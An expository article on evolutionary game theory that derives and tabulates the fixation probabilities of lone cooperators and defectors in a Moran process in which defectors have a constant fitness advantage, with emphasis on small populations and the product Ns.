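# Fixation probabilities of cooperators and defectors in small populations when defectors have a constant fitness advantage

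## Two strategies in a population of fixed size

In population genetics and evolutionary game theory, a type reaches fixation when its descendants or imitators take over the whole population. Its fixation probability is the chance that this happens when the type starts from a single individual. This probability depends on luck and on fitness, the rate at which individuals leave offspring or attract imitators. Luck matters more in small populations, where a type with lower fitness sometimes takes over.

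Individuals who help others to their own detriment have lower fitness than those who accept help and give none. In the classical theory, the population is infinitely large and helpers always disappear. In a group of five or ten, a single helper has a real chance of taking over, which can be nearly as high as a single non-helper's.

### The donation game

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Two players meet. A cooperator (C) pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A defector (D) pays nothing and gives nothing. Each player's payoff depends on both choices:

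| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperator receives** | b − c | −c |
| **A defector receives** | b | 0 |

Two cooperators earn b − c each, which is more than the zero that two defectors earn. But whatever the other player does, a player earns c more by defecting than by cooperating. This conflict makes the donation game a prisoner's dilemma, with only two parameters, b and c, instead of the four separate payoffs of the general case. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the donation game as the standard test case for theories of how cooperation evolves. The paper also covers the limit in which c rises to equal b, where mutual cooperation earns the players no more than mutual defection.

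To extend a model from one encounter to a population, theorists need a rule for who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, every individual is equally likely to meet or replace every other. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, treat this case as the baseline for measuring the effect of neighbourhoods and social networks.

Suppose a well-mixed population of N individuals contains i cooperators. A cooperator has i − 1 other cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, whereas a defector has i. Their average payoffs, as *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) sets them out, are therefore:

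- cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- defector: bi/(N − 1)

With N = 5, b = 3, c = 1 and two cooperators, the average payoff is −0.25 for a cooperator and 1.5 for a defector. Defectors earn more in every possible mix. They avoid the cost c, and each has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator does, because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift.

A common rule converts payoffs into fitness by setting fitness equal to 1 + β × payoff. The 1 represents everything in an individual's life apart from the game, and β is the selection intensity, which measures how strongly the game affects reproduction. With β = 0.1, the cooperator in the example has a fitness of 0.975 and the defector 1.15. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) explains that reproduction can mean either that parents pass a strategy to their offspring through their genes or that people copy the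 behaviour of others who do well. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

### What happens in an infinite population

The classical model is the replicator equation. It follows the fraction of the population that uses each strategy and leaves chance out altogether. Write y for the fraction of defectors. Then

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (defectors' fitness − cooperators' fitness).

The factor y(1 − y) is zero when one type is absent and largest when the two are equally common, so change is slow near either end. In an infinite well-mixed population a cooperator and a defector face the same mix of partners and receive the same help on average. They differ only by the cost c. The fitness difference is then a positive constant, and the equation becomes dy/dt = k·y(1 − y), with k growing with c. If the population starts with a fraction y₀ of defectors, the solution is

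y(t) = y₀ / (y₀ + (1 − y₀)e^(−kt)).

The exponential term shrinks to zero for any positive k, so y always rises to 1, and a smaller advantage only makes the rise slower. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derive the equation from an imitation rule that gives k = βc/(b + c). They use b = 1, c = 0.5, β = 0.9 and 10% defectors at the start, which makes k 0.3. Defectors then reach half the population after about 7.3 units of time, where one unit gives each individual on average one opportunity to switch. If the cost c is 0.005 instead, the same rise takes about 490 units.

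### The Moran process

In a small population, a single birth or death can noticeably change the population's make-up. The Moran process is the simplest model that accounts for this. P. A. P. Moran published it in his 1958 paper *Random processes in genetics* as a modification of Sewall Wright's earlier model, in which all individuals reproduce at once and a new generation replaces the old one. In Moran's model, births and deaths happen one at a time, so generations overlap. The other standard reference is Moran's 1962 book *The Statistical Processes of Evolutionary Theory*.

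Take a population of five. Each time step goes as follows:

1. One of the five reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
2. The parent makes one copy of itself, with the same strategy.
3. The copy replaces one of the five original individuals at random. Fitness plays no part in this, and the copy may even replace its own parent.

The population therefore stays at exactly five. The number of defectors can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same.

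In Moran's original setting, each type had a fixed fitness. If a cooperator has fitness 1 and a defector has relative fitness r, the defector's advantage is s = r − 1. When r = 1.1, a defector is 10% more likely than a given cooperator to be the parent in each step. The advantage is constant, or frequency-independent, if r does not depend on the number of defectors.

Suppose that r = 1.1 and the five consist of three cooperators and two defectors. Total fitness is 3 + 2.2 = 5.2. The parent is a defector with probability 2.2/5.2, and the copy replaces a cooperator with probability 3/5, so the defectors gain a member with probability 0.254. For them to lose one, a cooperator must reproduce (3/5.2) and the copy must replace a defector (2/5), which has probability 0.231. In the remaining half or so of cases a copy replaces an individual of its own type and nothing changes. The same calculation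 for every mixed population of five gives:

| Defectors now | One more after the step (r = 1.1) | One fewer after the step (r = 1.1) | Either change, if fitness were equal (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.160 each |
| 2 | 0.254 | 0.231 | 0.240 each |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.240 each |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.160 each |

When r = 1, the number of defectors is equally likely to rise or fall, and this random change is called drift. With a 10% advantage, the change is still mostly random, but in every row a gain is exactly 1.1 times as likely as a loss. This fixed ratio leads to an exact formula for the fixation probability.

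Fitness need not be constant, and in games it usually depends on the strategies of the others present. A textbook chapter, *Moran Process*, describes a reading group of four in which each member cites either a textbook or a newer preprint and gains by citing what the others cite. A lone preprint-citer has a fitness of 3, while the others have 6 each. When the group is evenly split, each preprint-citer has 4 and each textbook-citer has 3. When there are three preprint-citers, they have 5 each and the last textbook-citer has 0. No single r describes this group, because the advantage shifts from the textbook-citers to the preprint-citers as the preprint spreads.

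*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) brought the Moran process into game theory by letting fitness depend on payoffs in this way. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) developed the mathematics in more detail and kept constant selection as a special case. The donation game is close to that case, but r is exactly constant only under particular rules for converting payoffs into fitness.

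### Why one strategy must take over

Once all five individuals are defectors, only defectors can be copied, so the population stays that way unless a copying error, or mutation, reintroduces cooperation. Likewise, a population of five cooperators stays cooperative unless mutation introduces defection. Without mutation, these two states are absorbing, meaning the process can enter them but not leave, and every other state is temporary.

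The population cannot stay mixed forever. With five individuals, any mixed population is at most two steps from all-C or all-D. If r = 1.1, its chance of reaching one of those states within two steps is at least 3.6%. The chance that it is still mixed after 200 steps is therefore at most 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5%, and after 1,000 steps it is below one in ten million. The same argument works for any N and any positive, finite r, because there is always some minimum chance of reaching all-C or all-D within a fixed number of steps. This includes r = 1, so two equally fit types cannot coexist indefinitely in a finite population either.

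Fixation is certain but can take a very long time. In some games each strategy does better when it is rare, so selection keeps pushing the population back towards a mixture. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the average time to fixation then grows exponentially with N. Selection does not maintain a mixture in the donation game, because defectors have the higher fitness in every mix.

The finite-population model approaches the infinite one as N grows. Traulsen and colleagues simulated populations of different sizes and compared them with the deterministic equations. The gap in the average fraction of defectors shrank in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs. In the limit, the Moran process follows a version of the replicator equation that reaches the same end state as the standard one at a different speed. The classical result that defectors always take over therefore holds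 only in the limit. At N = 5, defectors often die out when a run begins with just one.

### Fixation probabilities and the neutral benchmark

Two numbers describe how the contest ends:

- **ρ_C** is the probability that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over the population.
- **ρ_D** is the probability that a single defector among N − 1 cooperators takes over.

ρ_C and ρ_D need not add up to 1, because they refer to different starting populations. A population that starts with one cooperator and N − 1 defectors ends all-C with probability ρ_C and all-D with probability 1 − ρ_C. ρ_D is the probability that one defector displaces N − 1 cooperators, which is much harder than N − 1 defectors displacing one cooperator.

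A fixation probability is the share of many repeated histories in which a strategy takes over the whole population. In the reading group of four, a lone preprint-citer has an exact probability of 2/9, or 22.2%, of converting everybody, and did so in 21.1% of 2,000 simulated runs.

Whether a fixation probability is high or low depends on what chance alone would produce. Suppose each of the N individuals has its own surname, every copy inherits its parent's surname, and all individuals have equal fitness. A surname disappears when its last bearer dies, and no new ones arise, so by the argument about absorbing states the population ends with a single surname. The rules treat all individuals alike, so each surname has the same chance of being the one that remains. These chances add up to 1, so each is 1/N.

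In the neutral benchmark, r = 1 and ρ_C = ρ_D = 1/N, which is 20% in a population of five and 0.1% in a population of a thousand. By the same argument, a group of i cooperators takes over with probability i/N, because any one of their i lineages may be the survivor. The argument does not depend on the details of the Moran process. *Mathematical Population Genetics* (Ewens, 2006) uses it for Wright's model, in which the whole generation is replaced at once. All genes eventually descend from a single gene in the starting population, and the chance that this ancestor is of a given type equals that type's initial share.

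Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues define selection as favouring the replacement of one strategy by another if the new strategy's fixation probability is above the benchmark of 1/N, and as opposing it if the probability is below 1/N. When defectors have a constant advantage, ρ_D is above 1/N and ρ_C is below it.

Part of the surname argument still holds when defectors have an advantage. In a population of one defector and four cooperators, the cooperators remain interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. If the defector has a probability ρ_D of being that ancestor, each cooperator has a probability of (1 − ρ_D)/4. When the defector's chance rises from 20% to 24%, each cooperator's falls from 20% to 19%.

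## The fixation formula for a constant fitness advantage

With a constant advantage, the chance that a lone defector or a lone cooperator takes over depends only on the population size N and the defectors' relative fitness r. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) cites a 1959 paper by Moran for the exact formula, and *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) derives it for two versions of a gene. The derivation uses the probabilities of a single step to relate the fixation probability in each state of the population to those in neighbouring states, then adds up the differences between neighbours.

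### Gains and losses in a single step

Suppose that i of the N individuals are defectors with fitness r, and the other N − i are cooperators with fitness 1. Total fitness is ir + N − i. The same calculation as for the population of five gives the probability that the defectors gain a member:

P(gain) = ir/(ir + N − i) × (N − i)/N

The probability that they lose one is:

P(loss) = (N − i)/(ir + N − i) × i/N

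Both expressions contain i(N − i) and both have the same denominator. When we divide one by the other, everything cancels except r:

P(gain)/P(loss) = r

This holds in every mixed population, whatever the value of i.

The probability that a step changes the number of defectors does depend on i. In a population of 100 with r = 1.1, only about 2% of steps change it when there is one defector, but half do when there are 50. This affects how long a takeover lasts but not each type's chance of taking over, so to calculate that chance we can skip the steps in which a copy replaces an individual of its own type. *Absorption Time of the Moran Process* (2013) calls the remaining steps "active steps". An active step adds a defector with probability r/(1 + r) and removes one with probability 1/(1 + r), which are 52.4% and 47.6% for r = 1.1.

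The number of defectors therefore changes like a gambler's stake in a slightly unfair game of coin tosses. The stake goes up or down by one with each toss, and the game ends when the stake reaches 0 or N.

### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ(i) be the probability that the defectors eventually take over when there are i of them now. Two values are obvious: φ(0) = 0, because there is nobody left to copy, and φ(N) = 1. In between, the next active step leads to either i + 1 or i − 1 defectors, and the process continues from there as if it had just begun. So

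φ(i) = r/(1 + r) × φ(i + 1) + 1/(1 + r) × φ(i − 1).

Multiplying by 1 + r and rearranging gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (1/r) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each additional defector raises the chance that defectors take over, but by only 1/r times as much as the one before. The first raises it from zero to φ(1), which is ρ_D by definition. The second raises it by ρ_D/r, the third by ρ_D/r², and the Nth by ρ_D/r^(N − 1).

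Now add up all N increases. Together they must take the probability from 0 to 1. Written out, the sum is [φ(1) − φ(0)] + [φ(2) − φ(1)] + … + [φ(N) − φ(N − 1)], in which every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is φ(N) − φ(0) = 1, so

1 = ρ_D × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N − 1)).

The bracket is a geometric series, and its sum is (1 − r^(−N))/(1 − 1/r). The fixation probability of a single defector is therefore

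**ρ_D = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−N)).**

In the population of five with r = 1.1, the five increases are 0.240, 0.218, 0.198, 0.180 and 0.164, which add up to 1. If we stop the sum after i terms, we get the probability for any starting number of defectors:

**φ(i) = (1 − r^(−i))/(1 − r^(−N)).**

With one, two, three and four defectors out of five, the chance that defectors take over is 24.0%, 45.8%, 65.6% and 83.6%. With equal fitness it would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If r is 1, the closed formula becomes 0/0, but the series still works because its N terms all equal 1, which gives the neutral benchmark of 1/N.

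The series has a simple sum only because r is the same in every state. Traulsen and Hauert carry out the same derivation for fitness that depends on the numbers of each type. Each term is then a product of k ratios instead of 1/r^k, with one ratio for each state the population passes through, and the sum generally has no short formula.

The Moran process is also easier to analyze because the number of each type changes by at most one per step. Wright's model replaces the whole generation at once, so the population can jump from almost any mixture to almost any other, and Traulsen and Hauert note that nobody can calculate its fixation probabilities exactly. *The survival of a mutant gene under selection. II* (Moran, 1960) starts from R. A. Fisher's approximation for Wright's model, which works as long as s²N is small.

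### The formula for a single cooperator

A single cooperator faces N − 1 defectors. It takes over if, and only if, those defectors fail to, so ρ_C = 1 − φ(N − 1). This is the last of the N increases, ρ_D/r^(N − 1). Inserting the formula for ρ_D and multiplying top and bottom by r^N gives

**ρ_C = (r − 1)/(r^N − 1).**

We can also get the fixation probability of a cooperator by replacing r with 1/r in the formula for ρ_D, because a cooperator's fitness relative to a defector's is 1/r. Taylor and colleagues give both formulas, for the two types under constant selection, as a baseline for games in which fitness varies.

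The ratio between the two probabilities is simpler than either of them:

**ρ_C/ρ_D = r^(−(N − 1)).**

The exponent comes from the surplus of gains over losses in a takeover. Any history in which a lone defector takes over goes from one defector to N, so it contains N − 1 more gains than losses. Swapping the labels C and D throughout gives a history in which a lone cooperator takes over. Each active step that was a defector's gain, with probability r/(1 + r), becomes a cooperator's gain, with probability 1/(1 + r), so it is r times less likely. Each loss becomes r times more likely. The swapped history is therefore r^(−(N − 1)) times as likely as the original.

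In a population of three, for example, the shortest takeover by a defector consists of two gains, and the mirrored takeover by a cooperator is r² times less likely. For a longer history, such as gain, loss, gain, gain, the mirrored version is r times less likely at each of the three gains and r times more likely at the one loss, so it is also r² times less likely overall. Since the factor is the same for every history, the total probability of takeover is also r² times lower for a cooperator than for a defector.

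McCandlish and colleagues call this identity "remarkable (albeit well-known)". They measure a type's advantage by ln r instead of r − 1. With this measure, the ratio of the favoured type's fixation probability to the other's is e raised to the power (N − 1) ln r. The exponent is the product of N − 1 and the advantage, so doubling N − 1 has the same effect on the ratio as squaring r. The ratio also determines how a population divides its time between the two strategies when mutation is rare.

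### Two and three individuals

In a population of two, with one cooperator and one defector, we can find the fixation probabilities without the formula. The defector reproduces with probability r/(1 + r) and the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + r). The copy then replaces its parent or the other individual, each with probability 1/2. So each step changes nothing with probability 1/2, and the first change leads to fixation. The defector reaches fixation with probability r/(1 + r) and the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + r).

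The formulas agree for N = 2. The defector's series is 1 + 1/r, so its fixation probability is r/(1 + r). The cooperator's probability, (r − 1)/(r² − 1), simplifies to 1/(1 + r). For r = 1.1, the defector's probability is 0.524 and the cooperator's is 0.476. They add up to 1 only because, with two individuals, both cases start from the same population of one defector and one cooperator.

In a population of three, a lone defector takes over if the number of defectors rises from one to three. If p is the chance of a gain in an active step, the chance of a loss is 1 − p. The number can rise twice in a row, with probability p², or rise to two and fall back to one, with probability p(1 − p), after which the process starts again. So ρ_D = p² + p(1 − p)ρ_D, which gives ρ_D = p²/(1 − p(1 − p)). For r = 1.1 this is 0.366, and the formula gives the same value, 1/(1 + 0.909 + 0.826) = 0.366.

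### A 10% advantage in populations of different sizes

With r = 1.1, the formulas give the following probabilities:

| Population size N | Neutral benchmark 1/N | Single defector, ρ_D | Single cooperator, ρ_C | Ratio ρ_C/ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.164 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.424 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.017 | 0.164 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.000007 | 0.00008 |

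If a defector is 10% more likely than a cooperator to reproduce at every step, a lone cooperator in a population of five has about two thirds of a lone defector's chance of taking over. In a population of 20, it has about one sixth. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator would take over about once in 138,000 attempts on average, and a lone defector about once in 11.

Both fixation probabilities fall as N rises. Between N = 20 and N = 100, the defector's drops only from 0.107 to 0.091, while the cooperator's drops by a factor of about 2,400.

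Because the ratio of gains to losses does not depend on N, the table's row for N = 10 also gives the chance that a lone individual's type ever reaches ten members in a larger population. In a population of 100, a lone defector's type reaches ten with probability 0.148, and from there it takes over with probability 0.61. A lone cooperator's type reaches ten with probability 0.063, less than half as often, and ten cooperators among 90 defectors have only about one chance in 8,600 of taking over. Cooperators can reach small numbers by luck, but in a large population they are very unlikely to grow from there to a takeover.

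### What happens as the population grows

For a cooperator, the denominator r^N − 1 grows exponentially with N, so in a fairly large population each additional individual divides ρ_C by about r. At r = 1.1, adding about seven individuals halves ρ_C, and adding 24 divides it by about ten. Between N = 100 and N = 200, ρ_C falls from about seven in a million to about five in ten billion, while the neutral benchmark 1/N only halves.

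As N grows, r^(−N) for a defector shrinks towards zero and the denominator approaches 1, so ρ_D falls towards 1 − 1/r. At r = 1.1 this limit is 1/11, or 9.1%, so a single defector with a 10% advantage dies out about ten times out of eleven, even in a population of a million. In a very large population, it would need more than twice a cooperator's fitness to have a better than even chance of taking over.

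The limit is the chance that a defector's descendants would last for ever if their number had no ceiling. Let q be the chance that a lone defector's lineage dies out in such a population. Two defectors die out only if their number falls from two to one and then from one to zero, and each of these falls has probability q. Looking at the first active step gives

q = 1/(1 + r) + r/(1 + r) × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/r. For r > 1, the probability of dying out is the smaller solution, 1/r. By the same reasoning, i defectors all die out with probability r^(−i).

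This gives a second derivation of the fixation formula. To last forever, a lineage must first reach N members, with probability ρ_D, and then never fall from N to zero, with probability 1 − r^(−N). The product of these probabilities must equal 1 − 1/r, so ρ_D = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−N)). The numerator is the probability of lasting forever, and the denominator corrects for the fact that a lineage in a real population cannot die out after reaching N members.

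How far is a finite population from the limit? One of the identities that McCandlish and colleagues list gives an exact answer, which in terms of r is

ρ_D − (1 − 1/r) = ρ_C/r.

At N = 20 the defector's fixation probability is 0.107, which is 0.016 above its limit, and ρ_C/r is also 0.016. A defector's chance of fixation therefore effectively stops depending on population size once a cooperator's chance becomes negligible.

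In a population of 100, raising the defectors' fitness advantage from 10% to 11% increases ρ_D from 0.091 to 0.099 but cuts ρ_C by more than half, from 7.3 to 3.2 in a million. ρ_C is more sensitive because the advantage works against cooperators at each of the N − 1 steps from one cooperator to N, so small differences compound.

*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* uses the same formula, with 1 + s in place of r, to follow a population through a long series of takeovers. When N is finite, the population can always move from any type to any other, given time. In the large-N limit, less fit types cannot take over, so the population eventually reaches a type that it cannot leave.

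The 9.1% limit for a single defector is consistent with the infinite-population equation, in which defectors always take over, because that equation starts with a fraction of defectors, not a single one. If 1% of a population of 10,000 defects, there are 100 defectors, and with r = 1.1 their chance of dying out is 1.1^(−100), or about 0.007%. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, stress that a very large finite population does not behave like an infinite one. *Quantifying stochastic establishment of mutants in microbial adaptation* starts from the fact that each new mutation begins in a single cell, however many bacteria there are in a flask.

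### Why the early steps decide a defector's fate

A lone defector's first active step is a loss with probability 1/(1 + r), which is 47.6% for a 10% advantage. Nearly half of all lone defectors therefore disappear before leaving a single lasting copy. The rest have two members, and two unlucky steps in a row are enough to wipe them out. Each further gain makes extinction less likely, because it takes a longer run of bad luck to undo. In a population of 100, the formula for i initial defectors gives:

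| Defectors now | Chance of a takeover, r = 1.1 | Chance of a takeover, equal fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Defectors are nearly certain to reach fixation once they make up half the population. Most of the uncertainty is already gone at 20 defectors, when four out of five individuals are still cooperators.

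Geneticists call a lineage established once it is large enough for selection to outweigh chance. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* puts the typical size at about 1/s, which is ten individuals for a 10% advantage. This threshold is rough, since ten defectors with that advantage still die out almost 40% of the time. For small s, a lineage of size 1/s reaches fixation with probability close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

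While defectors are rare in a large population, they hardly ever replace one another, so each one's descendants multiply or die out almost independently of the others'. Their early spread therefore resembles a branching process, a model in which every individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) use this resemblance in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* to prove an approximate fixation formula for a broad family of reproduction rules.

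A branching process also shows how quickly the losses happen. In the Moran process, the number of copies that a rare defector makes before it is its turn to go follows a geometric distribution with mean r. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives the chance that such a lineage dies out by a given generation. In this case it is

(1/r) × (1 − r^(−n))/(1 − r^(−n − 1)),

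where n counts generations of descent: copies are generation one, copies of copies generation two, and so on. For r = 1.1, 47.6% of lineages never reach generation one, 79.1% have ended by generation five and 86.0% by generation ten. The eventual total is 90.9%, so nearly nine in ten of the lineages that fail do so within five generations. After about 24 generations, the share still alive is within a tenth of its final value.

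A lone mutant runs a similar risk of early loss under other rules of reproduction. If the whole generation is replaced at once, one with a very small advantage has a probability of about 0.368 of leaving no offspring in the next generation, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*.

In a large population, selection has time to act on the few defectors that survive this early stage. In a population of five there is hardly any later stage, because a lineage with a 10% advantage normally counts as established only at ten individuals, twice the size of the whole population.

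## Why a small population hides a fitness difference

In a population of five, a 10% fitness advantage for defectors is easy to see. A lone defector reaches fixation 24% of the time and a lone cooperator 16.4%. With a 1% advantage, the same formulas give 20.4% and 19.6%, both close to the 20% that chance alone would produce. The advantage applies at every step whatever the population size, but in a small population one type usually disappears before the advantage has had much effect.

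### A slight bias in a short contest

When r = 1.01, an active step (one that changes the number of defectors) adds a defector with probability 101/201, or 50.25%. The probability would be exactly the same if a fair coin decided 200 of every 201 active steps on average and the defectors gained a member automatically in the other one. This automatic gain is called a push here. For an advantage of s = r − 1, an average of one active step in (2 + s)/s is a push, or about one in 2/s when s is small.

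If the two types are equally fit, a contest that starts with one defector lasts N − 1 active steps on average, by a standard result about fair coin-tossing games. In a population of ten that is nine steps, and a 1% advantage for defectors raises the average only to 9.1. With that advantage, each active step has a 1 in 201 chance of being a push, so a contest contains about 0.045 pushes on average. More than 95% of contests therefore contain no pushes and are decided by fair coin tosses alone.

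The average number of pushes, 0.045, also gives the fixation probability. Coin tosses leave the average number of defectors unchanged, and each push adds one defector. A population that starts with one defector therefore ends with 1.045 on average. Every contest ends with either ten defectors or none, so defectors take over in 10.45% of them.

Most of these contests are very short, because the lone defector soon dies out. A takeover lasts longer. When the two types are equally fit, a takeover that starts from one individual needs (N² − 1)/3 active steps on average, and its gains must outnumber its losses by N − 1. The table shows how many pushes a 1% advantage would provide in that many steps:

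| Population size N | Active steps in an average takeover, equal fitness | Pushes in that many steps, r = 1.01 | Surplus of gains needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 100 | 3,333 | 17 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 333,333 | 1,658 | 999 |

In a population of ten, chance has to provide nearly all of the surplus of gains over losses that defectors need to take over. In a population of 1,000, the fitness advantage would provide more than enough by itself, and defectors take over much faster than they would by chance. The number of steps in a takeover by chance grows with N², while the surplus needed grows only with N, so the gains from the fitness advantage, relative to the surplus needed, grow in proportion to both N and s.

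### The approximation for a small advantage

The fixation formulas lead to the same result. The defector's formula came from the series 1/ρ_D = 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N − 1). If s is small, each term 1/r^k is close to 1 − ks. The N terms then add up to N minus s times the sum of the numbers from 0 to N − 1, which is N(N − 1)/2:

1/ρ_D ≈ N × [1 − s(N − 1)/2]

For a cooperator the terms are r^k ≈ 1 + ks, so the minus sign becomes a plus. Inverting both expressions gives

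**ρ_D ≈ 1/N + s(N − 1)/(2N)** and **ρ_C ≈ 1/N − s(N − 1)/(2N).**

At N = 10 and s = 0.01, the correction is 0.0045, so the approximation gives fixation probabilities of 0.1045 for the defector and 0.0955 for the cooperator. The exact values are 0.1045 and 0.0956. McCandlish and colleagues trace this approximation to a more general expression that Alan Robertson published in 1960, in a theory of how far selective breeding can change a plant or animal.

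The advantage changes each fixation probability by about s(N − 1)/2 of its neutral value, 1/N. That fraction is 4.5% in a population of ten and about 50% in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000 it is about 500%, and the approximation gives the cooperator an impossible probability of −0.004. The approximation fails because it treats the length of the contest as fixed, when a large advantage keeps the defectors' lineage alive for longer and so gives selection more time to act.

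McCandlish and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for an advantage of any size. In terms of r, a lone defector's fixation probability is at most r^((N − 1)/2) times the neutral benchmark, and a lone cooperator's is at most r^(−(N − 1)/2) times it. With ten individuals and a 1% advantage, the defector's probability can therefore exceed the benchmark by at most 4.6%.

### The product Ns

The correction depends on N and s almost entirely through their product. McCandlish and colleagues give the exact form of this rule for large populations. If N grows while Ns stays at a fixed value S, then

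N × ρ_D approaches S/(1 − e^(−S)) and N × ρ_C approaches S/(e^S − 1).

Both expressions compare a lone individual's fixation probability with the neutral benchmark, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Ns | Lone defector, N × ρ_D | Lone cooperator, N × ρ_C | Ratio ρ_C/ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
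| 5 | 5.03 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

When Ns is well below 1, both types reach fixation about as often as chance would predict. When it is well above 1, a cooperator has almost no chance of fixation, and a defector's chance no longer depends on the neutral benchmark, 1/N. Ns reaches 1 at N = 10 for a 10% advantage, at N = 100 for a 1% advantage, and at N = 1,000 for a 0.1% advantage. A population is "small" relative to an advantage s when N is well below 1/s, which is roughly the size at which a lineage counts as established.

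The table shows a gradual change, but geneticists have used cut-offs for convenience. McCandlish and colleagues describe a rule from a 1982 paper by W. G. Hill, which in large populations sets the cut-offs at Ns = 2 for a favoured type and Ns = −2 for a disfavoured one. Between them, the rule uses the straight-line approximation for the fixation probability. Above the upper cut-off the approximation is s, and below the lower one it is zero. The cut-offs are crude, since a lone cooperator still has 31% of the neutral chance at Ns = 2.

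How well does the product work as a summary when N is small? With Ns = 1, the exact formulas give the following:

| N | s | N × ρ_D | N × ρ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.58 | 0.58 |

The three populations differ a hundredfold in size and in the strength of selection, but the results differ by less than 10%.

Geneticists rely on this rule when they simulate a large population with a smaller one. To save computing time, they divide the population size by some factor and multiply the selection coefficient by the same factor. If the factor is 100, a new mutation's fixation probability is 100 times higher in the simulation than in the real population. But its ratio to the neutral benchmark is the same in both, so the simulation correctly shows how strongly selection favours or opposes the mutation. The method works only if the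 multiplied coefficient is still small. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) gives the example of a mutation that lowers fitness by 10%. With a factor of 100, its coefficient becomes −10, which has no meaning.

### A 1% advantage at three population sizes

The exact formulas for r = 1.01 give the following results:

| N | Neutral benchmark 1/N | ρ_D | ρ_C | N × ρ_C | ρ_C/ρ_D |
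|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1045 | 0.0956 | 0.956 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0157 | 0.0059 | 0.587 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The last three columns answer different questions about cooperators, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

ρ_C is the chance that one particular cooperator takes over. It is 16 times higher in a population of ten than in a population of 100, which may look like a large benefit of small size. But a tenfold increase would occur even if cooperators had no disadvantage, because the neutral benchmark 1/N is ten times higher. Only the remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the weaker effect of selection.

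N × ρ_C is a cooperator's chance of taking over relative to the neutral chance, 1/N. It is 96% in a population of ten and 59% in a population of 100. It is also proportional to the rate at which cooperators take over if individuals in both populations are equally likely to turn into cooperators. The larger population produces ten times as many new cooperators, which exactly offsets its tenfold lower neutral chance.

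ρ_C/ρ_D compares a cooperator with a defector instead of with a neutral individual. It is lower than N × ρ_C because the defector does better than neutral. In a population of 100, the cooperator has 59% of a neutral individual's chance but only 37% of a defector's.

Both fixation probabilities fall as N rises, so *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion*, which studies other rules of reproduction, uses a relative measure on which cooperation becomes favoured at 0.5. The share ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) has the same threshold, and for the three populations above it is 0.478, 0.272 and 0.00005.

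The simple difference between the two probabilities hardly changes with population size. It is 0.0090 at N = 10, 0.0098 at N = 100 and 0.0099 at N = 1,000. The identity ρ_D − (1 − 1/r) = ρ_C/r from the previous section explains why, because rearranging it gives

ρ_D − ρ_C = (1 − 1/r) × (1 − ρ_C).

The first factor does not depend on N, and the second is close to 1 unless the population is tiny, so a defector's fixation probability is about one percentage point higher than a cooperator's at all three sizes. That difference is small compared with the neutral fixation probability of 10% in a population of ten, but large compared with the 0.1% in a population of 1,000.

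### When the advantage is irrelevant

Suppose an experimenter sets up many populations of ten, some with one cooperator among nine defectors and the others with one defector among nine cooperators, and records how often the lone individual's type takes over. The probability is 9.56% for a lone cooperator and 10.45% for a lone defector. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the experimenter needs about 17,600 populations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With populations of 100, about 1,700 of each kind are enough, and with populations of 1,000, about 800. The difference in probability is almost the same at all three sizes, but it is harder to detect in the smallest populations because many more takeovers happen by luck.

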